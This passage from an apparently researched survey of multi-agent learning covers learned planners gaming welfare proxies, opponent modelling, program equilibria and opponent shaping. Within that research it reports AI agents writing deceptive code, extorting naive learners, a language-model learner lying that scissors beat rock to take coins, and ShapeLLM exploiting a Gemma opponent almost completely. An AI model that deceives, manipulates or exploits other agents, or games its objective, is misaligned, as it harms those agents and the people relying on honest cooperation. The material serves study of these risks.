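A planner optimizes a measure of welfare, which can rise without anyone becoming better off. Karten and colleagues measure welfare as the sum of each worker's utility divided by its pre-tax income, to give poorer workers more weight. A worker with a utility of 100 and an income of 50 contributes 2. If the worker's income falls to 25 while redistribution keeps its utility at 100, it contributes 4. A planner could therefore improve its score by setting rules that lower earnings, an example of Goodhart's law.

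There is little direct evidence of learned planners exploiting such gaps, but the concern has influenced designs. *LLM Constitutional Multi-Agent Governance* (2026) places a filter between a language model that proposes policies and the agents they affect, because a policy can achieve its stated objective while violating constraints nobody wrote down. The paper evaluates the outcome with an "Ethical Cooperation Score", the product of several measures. This score is also a proxy, so a planner trained to maximise it could exploit it.

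The algorithms work equally well for objectives that have nothing to do with the agents' welfare. RegretNet already maximises the seller's revenue. Baumann and colleagues note that a planner with no limit on its payments can make every agent care about the total payoff. The same power would let the planner's owner make them care about the owner's profit instead. Zheng and colleagues warn that someone could use a future version of their system to increase inequality and use its recommendations to deflect responsibility. *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), a follow-up to their work, does not endorse using its learned policies for real policymaking. Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and would leave decisions about implementation to elected people.

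The danger remains even when the agents elect the planner. When Karten and colleagues tried this with three workers, two of them repeatedly elected each other, and the third got about 25 per cent less utility. Koster and colleagues suggest building protection for minorities into the planner's objective, but someone would still have to decide which minorities to protect and how much weight to give them.

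## Opponent modelling: predicting other agents and acting on the prediction

An opponent model is an agent's prediction of how another agent will act. Agents need these predictions because their best action usually depends on what others will do. A planner that tests its rules on simulated agents needs them too, so that the simulated agents behave like real ones. The word "opponent" comes from early research on games such as chess, but researchers also use the term for partners.

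Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, define a model as a function from the history of an interaction to a prediction about another agent. The history may include the other agent's past actions and the situations in which it took them. The prediction is often a probability for each possible next action, but it can also be a goal, a plan or a label such as "aggressive". The modelling agent can use predicted actions to plan its own, or use a label to choose a strategy it prepared in advance.

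### Choosing among known types

An agent may already have a list of behaviours, called types, that the other agent might follow. It then only has to work out which type fits, which it can do with Bayes' rule.

Suppose A and B play the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and A thinks B is equally likely to play tit-for-tat or to always defect. Under either strategy, B mistakenly departs from it 10 per cent of the time. A cooperates in the first two rounds, and B defects in both.

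1. In round 1, tit-for-tat would defect only by mistake, with probability 0.1, while a constant defector would defect with probability 0.9. The probability that B plays tit-for-tat falls from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1.
2. In round 2, tit-for-tat would copy A's cooperation, so it would again defect with probability 0.1. The probability falls to (0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), or about 0.012.

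If B had cooperated in round 2, its two moves would have cancelled out and returned the probability to 0.5.

A can now decide whether to cooperate in round 3. If each round has an 80 per cent chance of leading to another, and there are no more mistakes, cooperating with tit-for-tat is worth 10 to A and defecting is worth 7, as with a grim trigger. Against a constant defector, cooperating once more lowers A's payoff by 1, after which A knows what it is facing. A should therefore cooperate if the probability of tit-for-tat is above 1/4, which means defecting at 0.012 and cooperating at 0.5.

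A's own moves affect how much it can learn. If A had defected in round 1, both types would probably have defected in round 2, so A would have learned little from B's second move. An agent can act to gain information, but a test may also change how the other agent behaves. For example, one exploratory defection against an agent playing grim trigger permanently ends cooperation.

This method can identify the right type after only a few observations. Albrecht and Stone report that it can also work when the true type is missing, as long as the list contains something similar. Otherwise the agent may become certain of something false, because the probabilities only compare the listed types with one another. Suppose B tosses a coin every round while A always cooperates. The odds of tit-for-tat rise ninefold each time B cooperates and fall ninefold each time it defects. After 12 cooperations and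 8 defections, A would be more than 99.9 per cent sure of tit-for-tat and would expect B to cooperate 90 per cent of the time, when the correct figure is 50 per cent.

### Learning a policy from observed actions

An agent without a list of types can build a model from the actions it sees. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, it counts how often the other agent has taken each action. If B has thrown rock in half of the rounds of rock-paper-scissors so far, A predicts rock with probability one half.

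Simple counts fail when the other agent reacts to what A does. If A alternates between cooperating and defecting, a tit-for-tat partner cooperates about half the time, but the count doesn't show that A's previous move determines the partner's next one. A can fix this by keeping separate counts for rounds after it cooperated and rounds after it defected. But A may not know which parts of the history matter. A round of the prisoner's dilemma has four possible outcomes, so five rounds have 1,024 possible histories, and A will rarely see most of them. Some methods therefore look for the shortest history that predicts well, while others fit a compact model, such as a decision tree or a neural network.

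Agent A can also try to infer agent B's payoffs from B's choices. If it succeeds, it can predict what B will do in a new situation by calculating which action would serve B best. This assumes that B has stable preferences and acts on them competently, which is doubtful for language models whose choices change with the order of the options.

### Recursive reasoning

B may be predicting A at the same time, so A may have to predict B's prediction. In the traveler's dilemma from the experiments of Tewolde and colleagues, each agent gains by naming a slightly lower number than the other. If A expects B to name 5, the maximum, A should name 4. If A expects B to reason the same way and name 4, A should name 3, and one more step of reasoning leads to 2. Reasoning too many steps ahead can lower A's payoff. If B simply names 5, A earns 6 by naming 4 but only 4 by naming 2.

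Recursive methods stop at a fixed depth, where they assume simple behaviour such as choosing at random. Each extra level takes more computation, especially if the modeller is unsure of the other agent's payoffs and must work through several possibilities. The method also assumes that the modeller thinks one step further than the agent it models, so two agents that use it on each other cannot both be right. Albrecht and Stone describe a model fitted to a large body of human play, in which people reasoned about 1.5 levels deep on average. Artificial agents tested in games such as repeated rock-paper-scissors gained no significant benefit from going beyond two levels.

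### Implicit models

A neural network can learn to predict other agents without a separate component for doing so. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained networks that could see the full history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each network played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a simple opponent that responded only to the outcome of the previous round, with a randomly drawn probability of cooperating after each possible outcome.

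The networks received no label for the opponent, so to do well they had to infer how it played from its moves. In tests, networks trained only on the simple opponents moved towards the best response to each one within a single game. Their weights did not change during the game, so the adaptation came from how they processed the history in their context, the information a network has available when it chooses an action. Language models also adapt to what is in their context, but these networks were small and played only one type of game.

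The learning agents learned to cooperate with each other when the full mixture of opponents was present. They ended in mutual defection if the researchers told them at the start whom they were facing or removed the simple opponents. Cooperation seems to have depended on the agents having to adapt to an unknown partner, because an agent that adapts can be influenced by others. When the researchers froze an adaptive network and trained a second one against it, the second learned to push the first into cooperating on unfair terms. Pairs of agents with this skill then pushed each other towards cooperation, which is a form of opponent shaping (choosing actions for their effect on what another agent learns).

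With implicit models, the designer does not have to list types or decide which parts of the history matter. However, an operator cannot easily find out what such a network predicts its partner will do, or notice that the prediction is wrong before the network acts.

### The cost of a wrong prediction

Acting on even a good model of an opponent can be dangerous. Suppose agent A is playing rock-paper-scissors and predicts that agent B will throw rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win scores 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A's best response is to throw paper every round, which beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, for an average score of 0.25 per round. But if B switches to throwing only scissors, A scores −1 every round.

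The equilibrium strategy, throwing each with probability one third, averages zero whatever B does. A can mix the two by using the best response in a fraction *q* of rounds and the equilibrium strategy in the rest. On average per round, A then gains 0.25*q* if the model is right and loses *q* at worst. Mixing reduces the gain and the risk by the same proportion, so it does not improve the trade-off.

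Michael Johanson and colleagues developed a better method, the restricted Nash response, for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. As *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) explains, the agent solves an altered game in which the opponent follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise plays its best response to the agent's strategy. A higher *p* means the agent trusts its model more.

In the example, A should play the equilibrium strategy if *p* is below 2/3 and always throw paper if *p* is above 8/9. Between those values, it should throw rock a third of the time, paper two thirds of the time and never scissors. The table compares this last strategy with a mixture that has the same worst-case loss.

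| A's strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Average gain if the model is right | Worst average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture with *q* = 1/3 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Restricted Nash response | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Always paper | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

The restricted Nash response earns twice as much as the mixture for the same risk. Throwing more paper exposes A to scissors, which rock beats. The mixture gives up some rock, while the restricted response keeps it and gives up scissors instead, which does worst against the modelled opponent.

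Solving the altered game is hard when the game is large. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) presents a version that searches only a limited number of moves ahead. It still lets the designer choose between exploiting the predicted opponent and staying safe against one that plays differently.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

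An agent that plays many rounds can also vary its risk over time. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm studied this approach in 2015. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) describes their strategies as trading exploitation against an explicit safety allowance, which depends on the opponent model and the history of the match. Exploitation is safe in this sense if the agent still expects to earn at least the value of the game, the payoff that equilibrium play guarantees.

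Suppose B has a fourth throw that loses to everything. A could earn such an allowance if B used that throw while A was playing the equilibrium strategy, because A would win 1 that it could not have expected from a competent opponent. A could then use the restricted Nash response from the table for three rounds, risking a third each time, and still average at least zero overall.

Lucky wins must not count towards the allowance. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy wins a third of its rounds by chance, however B plays. If A took risks after every win and played safely after every loss, an opponent that saw the pattern could make it lose on average. No throw is a mistake against the equilibrium strategy, so A receives no gifts and cannot exploit B without risking its guarantee.

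These calculations require A to know the value of the game. In large games such as no-limit Texas Hold'em, programs have only an approximate equilibrium. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, therefore replace the value of the game with the worst result the agent's approximate strategy could produce. The agent can then exploit opponents while keeping a weaker guarantee. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, the agent bases its counter-strategies on how often the opponent has taken each action. Before using one, it calculates how much a best-responding opponent could win against it.

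Most of this work concerns two-player games with directly opposed interests, though *Safe Equilibrium* extends the approach to games with several players or partly shared interests. An agent that insists on safety will still never cooperate first in the prisoner's dilemma, because only defection guarantees a payoff of at least 1. To start cooperating with a stranger, an agent has to accept some chance of getting 0.

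### When both agents are modelling

A model built from past actions can be out of date by the time the agent uses it. If A starts throwing paper against an opponent that favours rock, the opponent will learn to throw less rock and A's advantage will disappear. Giving more weight to recent moves helps A keep up, but it leaves A with less evidence and makes A easier to mislead. An opponent that knows about the model can throw rock for 50 rounds to draw A into playing paper, then switch to scissors. Many methods for recognising another agent's plans ignore such deception because they assume the observed agent does not know it is being watched.

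Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if two agents update their beliefs about each other by Bayes' rule and best-respond to those beliefs, they will eventually predict each other accurately and their play will approach a Nash equilibrium. The proof requires a "grain of truth", meaning that each agent must assign some probability to the other's actual strategy.

This condition is hard to meet. Suppose A thinks B always throws rock, always throws paper or always throws scissors. A's best policy is to watch B's first throw and then play whatever beats it in every later round. This policy is not one of the three constant strategies, so if B has the same list for A, B's list omits A's actual policy. Adding that policy to B's list changes B's best response, which may then be missing from A's list, and so on. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*,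 point out that a solution needs a set of hypotheses rich enough to contain the agents that reason with it.

Later results by John Nachbar, and by Dean Foster and Peyton Young, show that choosing better lists does not fully remove the difficulty. As Albrecht and Stone summarise them, in certain games and under certain conditions, agents cannot both have correct beliefs and play optimally given those beliefs. Rock-paper-scissors gives some idea why. If A and B could each predict the other's next throw with certainty, both would win, which is impossible. They can both be right if each throws at random and expects the other to do the same, but then every throw is equally good, so an agent that best-responds has no reason to keep randomising.

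Prediction can still be useful despite these results. Two drivers can each learn which side of the road the other keeps to, because the prediction remains true when both act on it. Prediction is least stable when each agent gains by surprising the other, so better opponent models are a more promising remedy for coordination failures than for adversarial ones.

### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues propose a theoretical answer to the problem of models within models. Their agents form beliefs about entire universes that include both the agent and its surroundings, so each agent has to predict its own actions as well as everyone else's. The researchers prove that a prediction method exists that can reason consistently about universes where other agents use the same method. An agent using it does not need to simulate an endless chain of "I think that you think", because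 its predictions already account for the agents predicting each other.

An agent's choice can also depend on whether it is predicting a copy of itself. Suppose B is an exact copy of A facing the same prisoner's dilemma. If A treats its own choice as evidence of what B will choose, it should expect 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates. If B matches A's choice only with probability *q*, then by the same reasoning A should expect 2*q* from cooperating and 3 − 2*q* from defecting, so cooperating is better when *q* is above 3/4.

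This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory considers only what the action causes. A's choice does not cause B's, and A earns 1 more by defecting whatever B does, so a causal reasoner defects against its own copy. Meulemans and colleagues argue for evidential reasoning on the grounds that agents are part of the world they predict, and that many AI agents will be built on the same models. This argument will not persuade someone who accepts the causal view, because it shows that the choices are correlated but not that one affects the other.

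Even on the evidential view, cooperation depends on how similar the agents are. An agent that overestimates the similarity will cooperate with a defector. The agents in Anthropic's turf war shared a model, but their different instructions were enough to set them against one another.

The theory's ideal agent has to consider every computable universe, which no computer could fully do. Meulemans and colleagues see a partial parallel in today's large models, many of which learn to predict both their own actions and what they observe. Researchers don't yet know whether ordinary training can make a network approximate the ideal reliably.

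Better prediction helps agents exploit others as well as cooperate with them, since the adversarial misalignment Manheim describes begins with a good model of the victim. The predicting agent's aims and the rules of the game determine whether the other agent benefits.

### Programs that read each other

In the extreme case of opponent modelling, an agent has an exact model of its opponent. Agents that are computer programs may be able to get one by reading each other's code before they act. Economists and computer scientists study this situation as an open-source game, in which each player submits a program that takes the other's code as input and then chooses an action. In a program equilibrium, a concept Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, no player can gain by replacing only its own program.

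In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose A and B both submit this program:

*If the other program's code is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the players meet only once, without payments or a mediator. The programs compare text without running each other, so they avoid an endless loop of prediction.

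The rule is fragile because an extra space or a different variable name is enough to cause defection. Two companies with the same intention could still write programs that defect against each other, leaving them with 1 each. Researchers have proposed more tolerant programs that respond to what the other program does.

In 2014, Mihaly Barasz and colleagues studied programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. Two such programs cooperate with each other. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each program would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The programs' logical system can prove this conditional claim. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The proof therefore exists, and with enough time both programs find it. In practice, searching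 for proofs may take too long, and no method can determine what every possible program will do.

Simulation is an alternative to proof, but if each program simulates the other in full, neither finishes. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5 per cent. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies the response. When two of these programs play each other, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 levels on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and every level above copies it, so both programs cooperate. Against a program that always defects, this program cooperates only 5 per cent of the time, so the defector's average payoff is 1.1, compared with 2 if it had cooperated.

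Reading code can also help an agent make threats. A could submit a program that cooperates 60 per cent of the time if B's program always cooperates, and defects otherwise. B gets 1.2 by accepting these terms and at most 1 by refusing, while A gets 2.4 if B accepts. Each player therefore has a reason to commit to such terms before the other does. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, compares this race to commit with a game of Chicken in which one driver throws out the steering wheel so that the other has to swerve. Transparency may expose a dangerous commitment early enough to stop it, but it also makes commitments more useful, because a commitment is less likely to influence the other player if they can't see it.

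### Language models in open-source games

Until recently, most work on open-source games was theoretical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could understand and write the programs. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed names and comments that might identify a strategy. Its accuracy fell only to 84 per cent when they replaced every name in the code with meaningless text.

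The models evidently did more than recognise famous strategies by name. But the question covers only part of what a player needs to know. The answer is "yes" for both tit-for-tat and a program that always cooperates, though only tit-for-tat punishes defection. The models were also less accurate with programs that made random choices.

In the next experiment, agents built on the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play ten rounds of a game, then revised them after seeing the opponent's previous code and the results. They did this ten times. Some agents had instructions simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit their opponents and were the only ones that often wrote misleading code. They took some advantage of the cooperative agents but did not do much better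 than their opponents.

The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first of the ten attempts and much less later. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which respond to past moves and work without access to the opponent's code. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repetition, so the experiment is only limited evidence that language models can reach a program equilibrium that depends on transparency.

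Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which the more successful types of agent spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take each other's coins, the agents told only to maximise their payoff displaced both other types. Being able to read and write code did not reliably protect cooperation. All the agents used the same model, and no experiment had more than two players in a game.

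*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' programs, and adds a procedure for improving the programs through written feedback. Both approaches are limited because most AI agents do not run on short programs. In a program, a human or another agent can find the line that determines when to defect. A large neural network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and usually no identifiable part of the network contains such a rule. Two networks can be checked for an exact match, but further training of either one would end the match, even if their behaviour stayed almost the same. Current methods are far from being able to prove how a large network will act in every situation.

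Simulation is more realistic, because one company could run a copy of another's model. But the copy would need the same instructions, memory and tools as the original, and it would show only how the model behaved in the cases tested. Some later work proposes that agents instead exchange a score of how similar they are, though someone would have to measure the similarity in a way that an agent could not fake.

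Language models can also get around the problem another way, by writing a short program to act for them. Other agents can then inspect the program without understanding the network that wrote it. Someone has to make sure that the agent runs the program it has shown and cannot act outside it. The program also has to be simple enough to check, which will be difficult for open-ended work such as negotiating a contract or maintaining a codebase. Whoever receives the code can look for weaknesses in it as well as for proof that it will cooperate.

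## Opponent shaping: influencing how other agents learn

An agent with an opponent model can predict what another agent will do. If the other agent is still learning, its later behaviour also depends on what it experiences now, so the first agent can choose its actions partly to influence what the other learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping.

### Why independent learners end up defecting

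A naive learner changes its policy to raise its own payoff and treats the other agents as a fixed part of its environment. Two naive learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually end up defecting, even when future rounds are likely enough to make cooperation an equilibrium.

A simplified case shows how this happens. Suppose agent B cooperates in each round with probability *y*. Agent A cooperates with probability *r* if B cooperated in the previous round, and always defects if B defected. With *r* = 1, A plays tit-for-tat. Over many rounds, the average payoffs are

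A's payoff = 1 + 2*y* − *ry*

B's payoff = 1 + (2*r* − 1)*y*

B gains by cooperating more if *r* is above 1/2 and less if *r* is below 1/2. But for any given *y*, A gains by lowering *r*, because A then cooperates less while B, for the moment, cooperates just as much. A naive A therefore keeps lowering *r*. Once *r* falls below 1/2, B learns to stop cooperating, and both get a payoff of 1. Each step raised the payoff of the agent that took it, with the other agent's behavior held fixed.

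### Looking one learning step ahead

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that has an agent maximise its payoff after the other agent's next learning step instead of its current payoff.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of A and B, the numbers that define their policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. The gradient ∇₂V₂ is the direction in which changing θ₂ raises V₂ fastest. If B is a naive learner, its next step is η∇₂V₂, where η sets the size of the step. A LOLA agent therefore maximises

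V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂))

If B's step is small, this is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + η ∇₂V₂ · ∇₂V₁

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. To find out how A should change θ₁, Foerster and colleagues differentiate this expression, leaving out the effect of θ₁ on ∇₂V₁. A then moves in the direction

∇₁V₁ + η ∇₂V₁ · ∇₁∇₂V₂

The first term is the naive learner's step. The added term is how much A would gain from a change in B's policy, multiplied by how much a change in A's policy alters the direction in which B learns.

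In the simplified case, suppose that *r* = 0.5, *y* = 0.2 and η = 0.1. Raising *r* immediately reduces A's payoff by 0.2 per unit, so a naive learner lowers *r*. But A gains 1.5 for each unit increase in *y*, and each unit of *r* adds 2 to B's incentive to raise *y*. The added term is therefore 0.1 × 1.5 × 2 = 0.3. The sum is −0.2 + 0.3 = +0.1, so a LOLA agent raises *r* above 0.5, and B starts to gain by cooperating.

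In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA's added term is zero. Whatever A does, B gains 1 by defecting, so A cannot change what B learns, and a LOLA agent defects like any other. Shaping works in the repeated game because A can make its later moves depend on B's earlier ones.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the prisoner's dilemma used here, but with every payoff 3 lower. With the 3 added back, pairs of naive learners averaged 1.02 per round over 50 training runs, and pairs of LOLA agents averaged 1.94. LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time, compared with 20.8 per cent for naive learners. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from samples of play, LOLA pairs still averaged 1.83. In the Coin Game, naive learners picked up coins of either colour, while LOLA agents picked up their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. That share fell to about 60 per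 cent when each agent had to infer the other's policy from its behaviour.

Against a naive learner, a LOLA agent averaged 1.72 and its opponent 1.46, so a naive learner's owner would have reason to switch to LOLA. A more elaborate agent that expected its partner to use LOLA got 1.83 against a LOLA agent, less than the 1.96 that an ordinary LOLA agent earned against another in that experiment. This suggested that LOLA would not set off a race towards ever deeper reasoning about learning. But Foerster and colleagues had tried only other gradient-based methods, and they expected that a wider search could find ways to exploit LOLA.

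### What the successors repaired

When two LOLA agents interact, each wrongly treats the other as naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting to being shaped. This can push the pair away from a stable outcome they have already reached. COLA trains a neural network to find update rules for both agents that are consistent when each accounts for the other's. An earlier method, Stable Opponent Shaping, blends LOLA with a more cautious variant that has strong convergence guarantees (*LOQA*, 2024).

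LOLA's results also depend on how the designer represents a policy. For example, a program can store the chance of cooperating as a probability or as log-odds. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50 per cent to 73 per cent, but raises 95 per cent only to 98 per cent. Two agents that behave identically can therefore learn differently if their policies are stored differently. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) introduces POLA, which measures the size of a learning step by the change in the agent's behaviour rather than in its parameters.

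A LOLA agent also looks only one step ahead and needs a formula for how its opponent learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) removes both limits with a method called M-FOS, which treats the whole learning process as a longer game. In this game, each move is the choice of a policy for an entire episode, the reward is the payoff from that episode, and the opponent learns between episodes. An agent trained on the longer game with ordinary reinforcement learning can learn to sacrifice reward in one episode for greater reward several episodes later, without calculating the opponent's gradients. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplifies the design to a single recurrent network, SHAPER, whose memory carries over from one episode to the next.

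Advantage Alignment, from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024), makes shaping almost as cheap as ordinary reinforcement learning. An action's advantage is how much better it is for an agent than what the agent could expect on average at that point. Ordinary learning makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment assumes that an opponent favours actions that have a high value for it, and from this derives a new score for each of A's actions:

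A's advantage + *w* × (sum of A's past advantages) × (B's advantage)

Here *w* is a weight, and older rounds count for less in the sum. Suppose A is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Counting only the current round, cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for A and +1 for B. If A's past advantages add up to +1 and *w* is 1, cooperating scores −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, and A learns to cooperate more. If they add up to −1, cooperating scores −1.5, and A learns to cooperate less. A therefore learns to help B after things have gone well for A and to withhold help after they have gone badly, which resembles tit-for-tat.

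### Extorting a naive learner

Tit-for-tat is not the best strategy against a naive learner. In the simplified case, B gains by cooperating whenever *r* is above 1/2, so A does not have to return all of B's cooperation. If A sets *r* = 0.8 and B always cooperates, A averages 2.2 and B averages 1.6. B's best response is still to cooperate in every round, because it gets only 1 if it always defects.

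This is a zero-determinant strategy, a type that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. It fixes a relationship between the two agents' long-run payoffs, whatever B does. With *r* = 0.8, A's gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is always twice B's, so B can raise its own payoff only by raising A's by twice as much. If B alternates between cooperating and defecting, for example, A averages 1.6 and B averages 1.3. With *r* just above 1/2, A would get almost 2.5 and B barely more than 1.

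B could refuse to cooperate until A offered fairer terms. But refusing immediately lowers B's reward, and a naive learner doesn't account for any later benefit because it treats A's policy as fixed. Two agents that both use the extortion strategy with *r* = 0.8 do badly, because sooner or later both defect in the same round and neither cooperates again.

An M-FOS agent's behaviour depends on its training partners. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), M-FOS agents trained against naive learners commonly learn to exploit them, while two M-FOS agents trained to shape each other learn to reciprocate.

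### A language model that shapes another

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model could influence another's training just by playing against it. Its method, ShapeLLM, adapts M-FOS and SHAPER to language models. Both agents were copies of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and each chose its action by producing a single token.

The opponent was a naive learner that updated its weights after every game of 20 rounds. The shaper's prompt gave the result of the last round and a running count of outcomes from this and earlier games. The shaper updated its weights only after five games, to raise its total payoff across those games. Its training therefore rewarded actions that changed how the opponent would play later.

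The table gives the average payoff per round after training. In this prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. In matching pennies, one agent wins 1 from the other if their choices match and loses 1 if they differ. The last row is a prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper gets 6 for mutual cooperation.

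| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The first result goes beyond extortion. A zero-determinant extortion strategy leaves its victim with at least the payoff for mutual defection, since the victim would otherwise gain by defecting. This victim got 0.10 when it could have had at least 1, so it was not playing a best response. The shaper had found a weakness in how its opponent learned. A likely explanation is that an agent that rarely defects gets little evidence that defecting would raise its payoff. The course of training fits this explanation. The shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady while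 the opponent kept cooperating, and finally withdrew most of what remained.

Garcia Segura and colleagues got similar results against opponents that started out cooperating about 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. A naive learner still ended in mutual defection when they gave it a running count of the outcomes within each game. However, they adjusted the shaper's training settings for each game and sometimes for each opponent. An attacker facing an unfamiliar learner might not get the chance to do that.

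The last two rows of the table show that shaping can also help both sides. In the stag hunt, 90 per cent of naive runs settled on the worse equilibrium, while every pair with a shaper settled on the better one. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the shaper taught its opponent to cooperate and then did not betray it. But this result required doubling the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation. With ordinary payoffs, the same method produced the near-total exploitation in the first row, so an opponent can count on fair treatment only if the shaper benefits from it.

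### Training language models to reciprocate

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) looked for a training method that makes a language model cooperative but hard to exploit. They first used ordinary reinforcement learning to train models from several open-weight families against copies of themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model started out partly cooperative and learned to defect. The models also became greedy in two games about dividing goods.

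In one of these games, Trust-and-Split, two agents repeatedly divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The agent with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. The agents exchange one message each and then state how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they share the coins in proportion to their requests. The hands and requests then become public. If the agents are honest and give all the coins to whoever values them more, each averages 50 points per round. If both always ask for everything, each averages 27.5. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

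LOLA is impractical for language models because the computing resources it needs grow with the square of the number of parameters, so Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model eight times. They compared the results with a greedy version of the model, trained to maximise its own points, and a cooperative version, trained to maximise the two agents' combined points.

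| Pairing in Trust-and-Split | First agent's points | Second agent's points |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative and cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The Advantage Alignment agents gave up some of the gains from cooperation in return for much better protection against greedy agents, to which they lost little. They punished greedy requests but went back to cooperating when the other agent did. They also took somewhat more than their share from partners that always cooperated. Prompting the untrained model to play a strategy like tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two games.

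The researchers then froze an agent and trained a new learner to beat it. When the frozen agent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model running with low reasoning effort, the learner learned to exploit it. In some rounds, the learner claimed that scissors beat rock, so it should get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B went along with this. When the frozen agent was an Advantage Alignment agent, the learner ended up cooperating. The frozen agent still shaped the learner because its rewards and punishments made cooperation the best response.

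The training was less reliable. In two of the eight runs, the agents became greedy. With the same settings on another model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and produced garbled output. Training also requires access to both agents' payoffs. A developer that trains a model against copies of itself has this information, but rival companies would have to share it.

Advantage Alignment has little independent support. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, left it and LOQA out of a tournament of shaping methods because neither passed their checks against the published results. Small differences in implementation could explain these failures. The language-model study does not resolve this doubt because it shares three authors with the original paper, so another group would need to repeat its experiments.

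### Mutual extortion and cooperation

Weis and colleagues trained agents that had to work out how an unknown partner was playing, and these agents learned to shape each other without any special update rule. Each agent adapted quickly within a game, which made it a naive learner that others could extort, while slower training between games taught it to extort others.

The researchers tested each stage separately with two training methods. One was a standard form of reinforcement learning. In the other, the network simulated the next 15 rounds before choosing an action. When they trained a new agent against a frozen agent that adapted within the game, the new one averaged about 2.25 per round with the standard method and 1.9 with the simulating one. Two agents that honestly cooperate get 2 each per round, so the new agent beat that payoff only with the standard method.

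They then trained pairs of these extorters against each other. Two fixed extortion strategies end in mutual defection, but these agents were still adapting, so each one's pressure made the other more cooperative. Pairs that used the simulating method learned to cooperate. Pairs that used the standard method moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into defection, depending on the random starting point. With the full mixture of partners, both methods reached cooperation.

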